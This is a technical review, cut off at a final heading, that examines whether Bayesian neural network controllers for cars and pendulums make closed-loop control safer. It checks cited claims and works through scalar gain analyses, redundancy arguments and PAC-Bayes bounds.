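# Bayesian neural networks as robust controllers: the evidence that uncertain weights make control safer

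## What a Bayesian neural network controller is and what is claimed for it

A controller is a rule that turns the measured state of a physical system into an action. In a Bayesian neural network (BNN) controller, the rule is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. Researchers have tried such controllers mostly on simulated cars, model cars and textbook problems such as balancing a pendulum. Advocates say the distribution makes control more robust. Any such gain depends a good deal on how the controller uses the distribution, which the literature does not always make clear.

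A car that has to stay in its lane will serve as the example. The car on its road is the plant, meaning the physical system under control. Kumari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic AI controller that can drive with confidence*, built something close to this in a racing simulator: their network reads distances from laser sensors and returns a steering value, and it learned from recordings of a conventional feedback controller on a single track. In discrete time steps the arrangement is

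$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state (the car's offset from the lane centre, its heading, its speed), $u_t$ is the steering angle, $f$ is the plant and $\pi$ is the controller, also called the policy. Plant and controller together form a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the controller sees next. A steering error of one degree therefore does more than cost one degree. It moves the car to a slightly different place, possibly one that no training example covered, and the controller has to act again from there.

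### Stability, robustness and safety

A closed loop is stable if it returns to a target state after a disturbance and stays near that state. It is safe if it never enters a specified set of unsafe states, here any position with a wheel over the lane line. A controller is robust if it still performs acceptably when the plant, sensors or inputs differ from those its designers assumed.

A control loop can be stable or safe without being both. Suppose a gust pushes the car half a metre to the left. If the car swings back, crosses the right-hand line and then settles in the middle, the loop is stable but unsafe. If it weaves between the lines forever without touching either, the loop is safe but never settles. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) defines a safe run as one that avoids the unsafe states for all time, whether or not it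 settles. A controller that is stable and safe on dry asphalt may be neither on ice, in which case it lacks robustness.

Authors also use "robust" in different senses. Ashenafi, Sirichotiyakul and Satici (2022), in *Robustness of Control Design via Bayesian Learning*, count a controller as more robust if it stabilises a wider range of plants. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, require that the average score survive a change in the simulator's numerical scheme or time step, and that no whole region of runs score far below the average. They studied a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and found that some controllers with high average scores had runs that stayed bad for a long time, in some cases forever. They used interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding error, to prove that these runs exist.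 Most of the bad runs belonged to controllers written as short formulas. Deep networks had fewer, though the team also proved that an endless loop exists for one deep network. None of these controllers was Bayesian, but a good average score does not establish stability or safety for a Bayesian controller either.

### How training puts a distribution on the weights

Ordinary training looks for one weight vector $w$ that reproduces the recorded actions. Bayesian training begins with a prior $p(w)$, often a Gaussian centred on zero, which expresses how plausible each weight vector is before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the recorded examples $D$ if $w$ were the right weight vector. For steering, a common assumption is that each recorded angle equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise, so a weight vector with small squared error has a high likelihood.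 Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Many weight vectors fit the recordings about equally well. Their outputs are similar on the straights and gentle bends in the recordings, but may differ in a hairpin, which the recordings lack. Training an ordinary network keeps only one of these weight vectors, so its output doesn't reveal those differences.

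The data pair states with a teacher's actions, so this posterior expresses belief about which network imitates the teacher. *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes this explicit by defining a posterior over policies given demonstrations, then integrating over those policies to get a distribution over actions. The formula doesn't include the lane line or how the car responds to the wheel, so a network whose weights have high posterior probability can still steer the car off the road.

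Nobody can compute $p(D)$ exactly for a realistic network, because it is an integral over all weight vectors. Work on control therefore relies on three approximations.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, usually Gaussian, and adjusts its means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big].$$

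The expectation rewards a good fit to the data, and the KL term penalizes $q$ for moving away from the prior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used version, Bayes by Backprop, which uses the standard gradient methods of deep learning.

Monte Carlo dropout keeps one value per weight and randomly drops some of the weights, both during training and when the network is used. Each random pattern of dropped weights counts as one draw from the approximate posterior. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*, chose it for a model car because variational inference would have at least doubled the number of parameters, which was too many for the onboard computer.

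Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It simulates a particle moving through the space of weights so that, in the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The method produces a list of sampled weight vectors.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, applied all three approximations to steering from camera images. They kept the early image-processing layers fixed and put distributions only on the last few, so "Bayesian" can describe just part of a network. The approximation determines which controllers sampling can produce. A Gaussian gives every region of weight space some probability, including absurd ones. Dropout can produce only a finite, though enormous, number of networks, and a stored list of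 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples is limited to the networks on it. Lechner and colleagues conclude that a typical BNN with Gaussian weights is unsafe by default, since its output has a small but non-zero probability of falling in an unsafe range.

The uncertainty itself comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty stems from limited data, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty stems from noise or hidden variables, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describe the epistemic kind as a measure of familiarity, of how close a new situation lies to earlier ones; their examples of the aleatoric kind are an over-exposed image and a featureless wall. In the network of Lee and colleagues each of $K$ draws returns a steering command $\hat u_k$ and an estimate $\hat\sigma_k^2$ of the noise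 around it, and the total variance splits accordingly:

$$\sigma^2 \approx \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat u_k^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat u_k\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\sigma_k^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If one draw steers 10 degrees left and another steers 10 degrees right, each with no predicted noise, the variance is 100 square degrees, all of it epistemic. If both draws steer straight ahead and each predicts noise with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the variance is again 100 square degrees, but all of it is aleatoric. More training laps might reduce the difference between the draws, but they would not reduce real noise.

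### Four ways to run one network

A posterior over weights gives a distribution over outputs, but a controller must issue one command at a time, such as a single steering angle. There are four common ways to get that command from the posterior.

| Way of running the BNN | Action at step $t$ | Randomness during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | $\pi_w(x_t)$, with one $w$ for the whole run | Only at the start |
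| Per-step draws | $\pi_{w_t}(x_t)$, with a new $w_t$ at each step | At every step |
| Averaged action | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \pi_{w_k}(x_t)$, with $K$ new draws at each step | Some, shrinking as $K$ grows |
| Mean-weight controller | $\pi_\mu(x_t)$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean of the weights | None |

These are four different controllers, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. Suppose that one weight vector in a thousand steers dangerously. If the controller draws one vector per run, one run in a thousand is dangerous from start to finish. If it draws a new vector at every step, at 20 actions a second, a minute of driving uses 1,200 vectors, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about 70%. But each vector steers for only a twentieth of a second, and the next may correct the error. Which arrangement is worse depends on how quickly an error leads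 to harm. Drawing at every step also adds a risk of instability, because switching among controllers that are each stable can destabilise a loop, a standard result in control theory.

Averaging smooths out odd draws but can fail when the steering distribution is split between two directions. Michelmore and colleagues imagine an obstacle in the middle of the road, with half of the distribution pointing left and half pointing right. The mean aims straight at the obstacle. A controller using a single draw would steer to one side and could keep to it. A controller that drew again at every step would alternate between left and right, and since a car cannot respond fully to a command that lasts a twentieth of a second, its path could end up close to the average one. Michelmore and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by dividing the steering range into classes and acting on the most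 likely class, which is yet another controller.

The averaged action can differ completely from the action of the mean-weight controller. Consider a toy network that steers by $u = a\,b\,x$, where $x$ is the offset from the lane centre, and a posterior split evenly between the weights $(a,b) = (1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both give $u=-x$, which steers back towards the centre, and so does the average of their actions. With the mean weights, $(0,0)$, the car does not steer at all. A Gaussian approximation will usually settle around one of the two solutions, so in practice the mean-weight controller often drives tolerably, but this is not guaranteed and needs checking in each case.

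The randomness column matters most for the claim that uncertain weights make control safer. The mean-weight controller never acts at random and the averaged action is barely random, so if either outperforms an ordinary network, the benefit comes from using a distribution over weights during training or from combining many networks. Blundell and colleagues act on random draws for exploration, using Thompson sampling. The learner draws one weight vector and acts as though it were correct, which leads it to try options it is unsure about. A lane-keeping controller that has stopped learning does not get this benefit. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) also obtains control policies by sampling from a posterior, but their stability comes from network architectures with built-in guarantees, not from the sampling.

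### Other places for a BNN in the loop

In much of the literature on BNNs and control, the BNN provides information to a separate controller. It can serve as a model of the plant, $x_{t+1} = f_w(x_t,u_t)$, which predicts, for example, what a car will do if the wheel turns by a given angle. A separate algorithm then uses the predictions to choose the angle. Ashenafi and colleagues describe this as the common approach and contrast it with their own, which applies Bayesian learning directly to the controller. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) takes the common approach. It updates a distribution over the last layer of a plant model while the system runs, and a planner pursues the control objective and explores within safety constraints. A BNN can also correct the output of a perception system before the controller uses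 it, as in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026).

A Bayesian plant model represents uncertainty about how the car will respond. If its predictions vary widely on gravel, a planner has a direct reason to slow down or keep further from the edge. In a BNN controller, the uncertainty is about how to imitate the teacher, so high uncertainty on gravel means that the candidate networks disagree about the steering angle. That disagreement is useful to know about, but it doesn't predict where the car will go. Success with Bayesian plant models therefore gives only indirect support to Bayesian controllers.

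### The claim and its sources

In the abstract of *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) write that Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) are "proper choices of robust controllers for safety-critical control systems" because of the "introduced uncertainties and redundancies". They offer this claim as motivation. Their experiments measure how much of the posterior they can prove safe, and do not compare a BNN with an ordinary network under disturbance. In the introduction, they also warn that the closed loop may behave unsafely because BNNs are probabilistic, so they restrict the weights to a "safe weight set", from which any draw keeps the system safe.

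Zeng et al. cite McAllister et al. and Lee et al. for the claim about uncertainty. Their sentence about learning uncertainty while keeping the modelling power of deep networks had appeared almost word for word in the 2021 paper by Lechner et al., whose introduction doesn't mention redundancy. The claim about redundancy was added later, and Zeng et al. cite only Lee et al. for it.

McAllister and colleagues' argument concerns a whole driving system, which usually has perception, prediction and decision stages, so an early error can carry into the later ones. Their real example is the first fatality involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception stage confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and the mistake reached the planner as if it were certain. Their hypothetical example is a car approaching a junction where an oncoming vehicle is about to turn across its path,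 and the perception stage misses the indicator light. If that stage passes on a hard classification, the later stages get no sign that the vehicle might turn. Probabilities would let the prediction stage estimate how likely the vehicle is to block the way, and the decision stage could then react.

This is a good argument for carrying uncertainty forward to the point of decision, but it rests on a hypothetical scene, with no driving trial behind it, and little of it concerns the steering law. McAllister and colleagues want Bayesian tools in every component. For the decision stage, they recommend Bayesian decision theory, which means choosing the action with the highest expected utility given the remaining uncertainty, and they note that "the final control output will be a hard decision." Their argument doesn't require a car to steer by randomly drawn weights. They also acknowledge open problems.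 Common approximations can understate the variance by treating too many quantities as independent, and a designer may not know whether to work on a better uncertainty estimate or a better model.

### Three meanings of redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not necessarily stop it. The papers behind the claim use the word for three different things: many weight vectors within one BNN that each control acceptably, several separately trained controllers, and several sensors.

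Lee and colleagues' model car has three separate BNN controllers, one using the left camera, one using the right camera and one using satellite positioning. At each step, the car uses the output of the network with the lowest variance. They present this as the redundancy used in other safety-critical engineering, where backup systems guard against one faulty component. Zeng and colleagues describe the arrangement correctly in their review of earlier work. But when they say that a safe weight set "retains the redundancies of control", they mean the many weight vectors inside a single BNN. The experiment they cite did not test whether having many weight vectors provides any protection.

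Having more than one weight vector can be an advantage. Ordinary training produces a single vector, and if that vector mishandles a rare kind of bend, nothing offsets the flaw. Blundell and colleagues describe weight uncertainty as uncertainty about which network is appropriate, and list model averaging among its results. Averaging the outputs of networks with different flaws can dilute each flaw, but only if the controller combines those outputs. A controller that draws one weight vector and keeps it doesn't use the others, and neither does one that runs on the mean weights. A controller that draws a new vector at each step uses many in turn, but doesn't check which one is failing.

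A deeper problem is that one fault can disable every backup. Three backups that each fail on 1% of laps would all fail together on one lap in a million if their failures were independent, but on one lap in a hundred if a shared fault caused them all. Lee and colleagues warn that duplicates of a system remain vulnerable to faults in the underlying design, and that dissimilar backups with different hardware, software and control laws do better. Draws from one posterior are close to duplicates because they share an architecture, a training set, a teacher and, most importantly, a sensor. If the camera image is corrupt, every draw receives it. The draws may then disagree, which a monitor can act on, or they may agree on the wrong angle. In Lee and colleagues' trials, each network averaged its action over many draws, but when driving alone, each still crashed promptly once noise reached its sensor.

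## Mathematical analysis of a controller with one uncertain parameter

Ashenafi and colleagues make their mathematical case for Bayesian controllers using a plant with one state and one unknown parameter, and a controller with one weight. Almost every quantity has a formula, so a reader can check where the extra robustness comes from. *Robust Data-Driven Passivity-Based Control of Underactuated Systems via Neural Approximators* (Sirichotiyakul, Ashenafi and Satici, 2022) describes how the same group also tried a Bayesian controller on a simple pendulum, but the argument is easiest to test in the one-state example.

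### From an uncertain plant to a distribution of gains

The plant and its controller are

$$\dot x = px + u, \qquad u = \theta x.$$

For a car, $x$ could be the offset from the lane centre, $p$ the rate at which an uncorrected offset grows, and $\theta$ the gain, or how hard the controller steers in response. Substituting one equation into the other gives $\dot x = (p+\theta)x$, so the offset follows $x(t) = x_0 e^{(p+\theta)t}$, which shrinks if $p+\theta<0$ and grows if $p+\theta>0$. A gain $\theta$ therefore stabilises every plant with $p < -\theta$. Useful gains are negative, so from here on a "larger" gain means a more negative one.

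Stability alone would favour an enormous gain, but strong steering has a price. The cost to minimise is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(\tfrac12 q x^2 + \tfrac12 r u^2\right)dt,$$

where $q$ penalizes offset and $r$ penalizes steering effort. Starting from $x_0=1$, with a stable loop, the integral comes to

$$J_\infty = -\frac{q + r\theta^2}{4(p+\theta)}.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives $\theta^2 + 2p\theta - q/r = 0$. Only one root of this quadratic stabilises the plant:

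$$\theta^*(p) = -p - \sqrt{p^2 + q/r}.$$

A designer who knows $p$ can stop here. Ashenafi and colleagues suppose instead that $p$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\hat p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each possible plant has its own best gain, so the best gain has a distribution too. Inverting the formula gives $p = q/(2r\theta) - \theta/2$, and the usual change of variables gives the density, for $\theta<0$:

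$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma_p\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac12\left(1+\frac{q}{r\theta^2}\right)\exp\left\{-\frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\left(\frac{q}{2r\theta}-\frac{\theta}{2}-\hat p\right)^2\right\}.$$

They call this distribution a posterior, although the calculation uses no data. It expresses a belief about the plant, converted by a design formula, rather than a belief about how to imitate a teacher.

The paper's numerical example uses $q=100$, $r=1$, $\hat p=5$ and $\sigma_p=5$. Treating $p$ as exactly 5 gives a gain of −16.180. The mean of the gain distribution is −17.046, which stabilises slightly more plants. The paper therefore describes the Bayesian solution as more robust.

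Averaging over $p$ gives a larger gain because the size of the best gain, $p+\sqrt{p^2+q/r}$, curves upwards as $p$ increases. The average of an upward-curving function is at least its value at the average input (Jensen's inequality). The averaging step does not take stability into account, and if the function curved downwards, the same step would produce a smaller gain and a less robust controller.

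### How often each controller fails

Ashenafi and colleagues do not report how often each gain would fail, but their assumptions imply that the gain $\theta$ fails whenever $p$ exceeds $-\theta$. The probabilities in the table and all the costs except 8.09 were calculated for this report from their numbers.

| Controller | Plants it stabilises | Probability of instability | Cost if $p$ is in fact 5 |
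|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate gain, −16.180 | $p<16.180$ | 1.3% | 8.09 |
| Mean of the gain distribution, −17.046 | $p<17.046$ | 0.8% | 8.11 |
| A gain of −20, picked by hand | $p<20$ | 0.13% | 8.33 |
| Single draw from the gain distribution | Depends on the draw | 6.8% | Infinite on average |

The mean gain, −17.046, does better than the point estimate and performs almost as well on the expected plant. But that value isn't special. A designer could choose −20 without any Bayesian learning, which would make performance on the expected plant 3% worse and cut the chance of instability to about a tenth of its original value.

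A single draw does much worse than any of the fixed gains. Drawing a gain from the distribution amounts to imagining a plant $p'$ and applying the best gain for it, while the real plant $p$ is something else. The loop is unstable if $p > p' + \sqrt{p'^2+100}$, so the probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p'}\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{p'+\sqrt{p'^2+100}-5}{5}\right)\right] \approx 0.068,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and the average is a numerical integral. Half of the draws are larger than the point-estimate gain and so more robust than it. They cannot help much, though, because they can only reduce a failure rate that starts at 1.3%. The weak draws have far more room to do harm. A draw of $p'=0$ leads to a gain of −10, which fails on 16% of plants, and a draw of $p'=-5$ leads to a gain of about −6.2, which fails on 41%.

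The penalty depends on how wide the distribution is. A draw can fail only if the real plant exceeds the drawn one by more than 10, and with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5 the chance of that is below one in a trillion. This is why a single draw can be a reasonable choice after enough data. *Bayesian Algorithms Learn to Stabilize Unknown Continuous-Time Systems* (Shirani Faradonbeh and Shirani Faradonbeh, 2021) uses one this way. Its algorithm applies random inputs and random feedback gains for a short period, forms a posterior over the plant's matrices, draws one plant from it and computes the best gain for that plant. In 100 repeated simulations of an unstable three-state system, with suitable settings, this gain stabilised the plant with high probability after eight units of time. The randomness during the trial period produces data that distinguish one plant from another, and the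 controller keeps a fixed gain once the learning stops.

### Redrawing the gain during the run

Suppose now that the controller draws a new gain $\theta_k$ at fixed intervals of length $\Delta$. In the one-state example the effects simply multiply:

$$x(n\Delta) = x_0 \exp\left(\Delta \sum_{k=1}^{n} (p+\theta_k)\right).$$

Redrawing still produces bad gains, but each acts only until the next draw. The average growth rate over the run is $p$ plus the average of the gains drawn so far, which tends to $p + \mathbb{E}[\theta]$ by the law of large numbers. In the long run, redrawing therefore stabilises the same plants as the fixed mean gain, those with $p<17.046$, and fails on the remaining 0.8%. Averaging the actions of many draws at every step gives the same result, because for a linear controller the average action is the action of the average gain.

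Long-run stability is a weak standard for a car, however. A chance series of weak gains can let the offset grow large before stronger ones bring it back. Mean-square stability is stricter: the expected square of the state has to shrink to zero. It implies that the state itself dies out with probability one, as *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) notes, but the converse does not hold. For redrawn gains, the expected square shrinks only if

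$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{2(p+\theta)\Delta}\right] < 1.$$

When the controller redraws its gain every 0.05 units of time, numerical integration gives a limit of about $p<15.0$ for meeting the mean-square standard, and 2.3% of plants exceed it. With the gain fixed at its mean, the controller meets the standard on every plant up to $p=17.046$. Redrawing the gain therefore reduces robustness by this measure. Shortening the interval between draws raises the limit towards 17.046 but never past it.

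The cancellation also depends on the system having a single state. *Sensitivity to switching rates in stochastically switched ODEs* (Lawley, Mattingly and Reed, 2013) studies linear systems that jump at random times among several matrices. If the matrices commute, meaning that their order in a product makes no difference, a stable average guarantees that the state decays to zero. Ordinary numbers always commute, which covers the one-state case. For two states, the paper gives a pair of matrices that are each stable and have a stable average, yet the state grows without limit at intermediate switching rates. Slower switching gives each matrix time to settle the system, and faster switching makes the system follow the average. Fast enough random switching can also stabilise a system, as in another of the paper's examples, where both matrices are unstable but their average is stable. A fixed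 controller equal to the average would do the same without any switching.

### What the cost comparison measures

Ashenafi and colleagues conclude that the deterministic point-estimate design is overconfident, because it predicts a cost of 8.090 while the expected cost under uncertainty is 8.523.

But 8.523 is not the expected cost of any one controller. Putting the best gain back into the cost formula gives

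$$J^*(p) = \frac r2\left(p+\sqrt{p^2+q/r}\right) = -\frac{r}{2}\,\theta^*(p),$$

which is the lowest cost available to someone who knows $p$. Its average is half the average size of the gain, and half of 17.046 is 8.523. To achieve that average, a designer would have to measure $p$ for each plant and fit each one with its own gain, and then there would be no uncertainty left to design for.

Every fixed gain in this example has an infinite expected cost. A normal distribution gives some probability to arbitrarily large $p$, so every gain leaves some plants unstable, and on those plants the offset and the cost grow without bound. This is easy to miss because the formula for $J_\infty$ returns a negative number when $p+\theta>0$, where it no longer applies. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that a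 controller's average cost is infinite if it fails to stabilise a set of plants with non-zero probability. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) avoids this problem by considering only gains that stabilise every plant the distribution allows, and assumes that at least one exists. No such gain exists when $p$ is normally distributed. The point-estimate design is therefore overconfident by far more than the 5% difference between 8.090 and 8.523, but the Bayesian mean gain also has an infinite expected cost.

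Cutting off the tails of the distribution makes the comparison meaningful. For their last figure, Ashenafi and colleagues use a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, restricted to values between 0 and 6. With $q=r=1$, the point-estimate gain is −6.162, which already stabilises every plant in that range. This is because, for positive $\hat p$, the point-estimate gain always exceeds $2\hat p$ in magnitude, so it stabilises the plant even if the true $p$ is up to double the estimate.

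The cost can still be reduced. If we ignore measurement noise and average over the truncated distribution (again a calculation made for this report), the point-estimate gain has an expected cost of about 4.8. The mean of the best gains, −6.22, has an expected cost of about 4.6. A direct search for the fixed gain with the lowest expected cost gives roughly −8.1, with an expected cost of about 3.6. Averaging the best gains achieves only about a sixth of the available improvement because it doesn't account for how steeply the cost climbs as $p+\theta$ approaches zero. Reasoning about uncertainty therefore helps here, provided that the designer averages the costs rather than the gains.

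### Measurement noise pulls the gain the other way

The controller never sees the exact offset. Ashenafi and colleagues add measurement noise of size $\sigma$, which passes through the gain into the plant:

$$dx = (p+\theta)x\,dt + \theta\sigma\,dW,$$

where $W$ is a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random disturbance. A larger gain responds more strongly to real offsets and also to errors in the reading, so the noise term grows with $\theta$. Because the car now never settles completely, the cost keeps rising for as long as it drives, and the analysis has to stop at a finite time $T$. If $s=-(p+\theta)$ stands for the rate at which offsets shrink, their lemma for the expected cost on a given plant rearranges to

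$$\mathbb{E}[J\mid p] = \frac{q+r\theta^2}{4s}\left[D + \theta^2\sigma^2\left(T-\frac{D}{2s}\right)\right], \qquad D = 1-e^{-2sT}.$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the initial offset and the second from the noise.

The example has $q=r=1$, $T=\hat p=3$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma_p=0.6$. Ashenafi and colleagues report that the point-estimate gain of −6.162 has a predicted cost of 3.081 but a true expected cost of 14.907. However, their lemma gives 6.41 with $p$ fixed at 3, and 6.65 when averaged over the normal distribution of $p$ by numerical integration, both less than half the reported value. They don't show how they calculated 14.907, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear.

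The corrected figure is still more than twice the predicted cost, but uncertainty about the plant accounts for very little of the difference. Without noise, the expected cost would be about 3.2. Nearly all the rest comes from measurement noise, which adds about 1.2 per unit of time, so the apparent overconfidence depends on how long the run lasts.

Noise and plant uncertainty shift the best gain in opposite directions. If $p$ is known to be exactly 3, minimising the lemma's cost gives a gain of about −4.7. Restoring the uncertainty in $p$ moves the best gain to about −5.25, still smaller in magnitude than the point-estimate gain. Its expected cost is 6.09, 8% below the point estimate's 6.65. But it stabilises fewer plants, and the chance of instability rises from less than one in ten million to about one in eleven thousand. Ashenafi and colleagues observe that noise shrinks the best gain,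 and they claim a wider range of stabilised plants only when uncertainty about the plant is large. Their general conclusion that the Bayesian approach finds controllers which stabilise a wider range omits this condition, although the range narrows in their own example when both uncertainties are included.

When plant uncertainty is large, extremely improbable plants determine the best gain. At $\sigma_p=1.5$, the formula gives the point-estimate gain an expected cost of about two billion, even though only 1.8% of plants are unstable. Nearly all of this cost comes from plants with $p$ near 16.5, nine standard deviations above the mean. People who choose a normal distribution for a car's dynamics don't intend it to describe values that far out. Estimating the average from a few thousand sampled plants would almost certainly miss these values and give a different answer.

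### From one gain to a neural network

The example shows that a designer who allows for uncertainty about the plant can find a better fixed controller than one who trusts a single estimate. The argument does not require linearity, so it should carry over to neural networks, although several other features of the example do not carry over.

With one state, the gains that stabilise a given plant form an unbroken range, everything below $-p$, so the average of two stabilising gains always stabilises. Two states are enough to break this. Take the plant $\dot x = u$ with $u = Kx$, and the two gain matrices

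$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1&4\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\4&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each controller stabilises the plant, with both eigenvalues at −1. Under their average, the eigenvalues are 1 and −3, so the state grows exponentially in one direction. The averaged controller is still linear, but in a neural network, averaging the weights and averaging the actions give different controllers, and neither is certain to preserve stability.

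The way the best gain varies with $p$ also helped widen the stable range in the scalar example. A posterior learned by imitating a teacher does not contain this relationship unless the recordings cover many different plants.

### The same idea in classical robust design

Control engineers have long designed one fixed gain for a range of plants, so their methods are the natural standard of comparison for a Bayesian controller. Fujinami and colleagues compare three of these methods on linear plants with quadratic costs. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated plant as the true one, like the point-estimate gain above. Robust control draws a confidence region around the estimate and minimises the worst case within it. In their version, the worst case is the largest amount by which the controller's cost exceeds the best cost for the same plant. Domain randomization, which roboticists use to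 prepare controllers trained in simulation for real machines, minimises the average cost over a distribution of plants.

A scalar example shows how a small estimation error can matter. The true plant is $x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t + u_t$ plus noise, and the controller $u_t = k x_t$ stabilises it only if the multiplier $1.05 + k$ has magnitude below 1. The objective penalises control input heavily, so certainty equivalence, which treats the estimate as exact, chooses a small gain. With an estimate of 1.01, it returns $k = -0.0424$, which leaves a multiplier of 1.0076, and the loop is unstable. Robust control finds a stabilising gain for any confidence region that contains the true value and lies between 0.3 and 1.8.

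Fujinami and colleagues also tested the three methods on a three-state linear plant, over 500 random seeds. Robust control and domain randomization both stabilised it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched the convergence rate of certainty equivalence. They proved the corresponding result for large datasets but could not prove the advantage of domain randomization with little data. These improvements come from using a distribution over plants, and each resulting controller for the linear plant is a single fixed gain.

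Another classical method comes closer to random weights. The designer treats the plant's parameters as if they fluctuated randomly from one step to the next, and finds the best gain for this fictitious plant. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) sets the size of the fluctuations according to the uncertainty in a learned model, so the gain depends explicitly on that uncertainty. Additive noise does not have this effect on the best gain. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) shows that a gain which achieves mean-square stability on the fluctuating plant also stabilises the plant without fluctuations. The random parameters are used only in the design calculation, and the deployed controller has a constant gain.

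According to the uncertainty threshold principle, an early result for one-state systems recounted in *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Arbitrary Additive and Multiplicative Noise* (2014), mean-square stability over an unlimited time becomes impossible once the variance of the fluctuations passes a certain value. A designer who reaches that limit in a calculation can assume smaller fluctuations or collect more data, but a controller that redraws its weights while driving puts real fluctuations into the loop.

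## Bounds on the average cost of a distribution over controllers

PAC-Bayes control (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") needs only a sample of environments, whereas the one-parameter analysis needed an assumed distribution over plants. The designer runs candidate controllers in the sampled environments, and a theorem then gives an upper limit on their average cost in new environments from the same source. The theorem applies to a controller that the designer draws at random from a distribution over controllers, so the proof uses this distribution even if it doesn't improve the controller's performance.

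### The bound and a worked example

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) takes the theorem from the study of image classifiers and similar predictors and applies it to controllers. An environment $E$ can be an obstacle course, a gust of wind or an object to pick up. Running the controller with weights $w$ in $E$ for a fixed time produces a cost $C(w,E)$ between 0 and 1. For the lane-keeping car, the cost could be 1 if a wheel crosses the line and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is the probability of leaving the lane.

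The designer chooses a prior $P$ over weight vectors, then sees $N$ independent training environments and chooses a posterior $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample of environments,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[C(w,E)]}_{\text{true average cost}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[C(w,E_i)]}_{\text{empirical average cost}} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

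The KL term is the same divergence as in variational inference. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$, and it grows as training moves $Q$ away from $P$ or makes $Q$ narrower. The number $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading.

With $N=1{,}000$ environments, a KL of 20 and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm is about 8.75 and the square root is $\sqrt{28.75/2000}\approx 0.12$. If draws from $Q$ collided in 5% of training runs, the true collision rate is at most about 17%, with 99% confidence. Ten times as many environments would reduce the added 12 percentage points to about 4. At $N=1{,}000$, lowering $\delta$ to 0.0001 raises the confidence to 99.99% and adds only about one more point. Majumdar and colleagues train with this formula but report results from a tighter version without the square root, which would give about 12% here instead of 17%.

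An ordinary network with fixed weights doesn't fit the formula. Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* that the KL is finite only if $Q$ gives zero probability to anything to which $P$ gives zero probability. A continuous prior gives every weight vector zero probability, so a $Q$ concentrated on one vector has an infinite KL. In a large network, even moderate narrowing makes the KL large. If the distributions are Gaussian, halving a weight's standard deviation adds about 0.32 to the KL, even if its mean doesn't change. For 900 weights the total is 286, which adds 0.38 to the bound at $N=1{,}000$.

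Finite sets of controllers are an exception. If the prior is uniform over 50 controllers, a $Q$ that always picks the same one has a KL divergence of $\ln 50\approx 3.9$ from the prior, so the theorem covers that fixed controller.

The theorem assumes the single-draw arrangement, in which each run uses one weight vector from start to finish. The bound therefore doesn't cover the mean-weight controller or the averaged action. A designer could extend it to per-step draws by treating the whole sequence of draws as one long weight vector, but this multiplies the KL by the number of steps. Over 100 steps, a KL of 20 becomes 2,000 and the bound exceeds 1, which is uninformative because the cost is always between 0 and 1.

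### Why the prior has to come first

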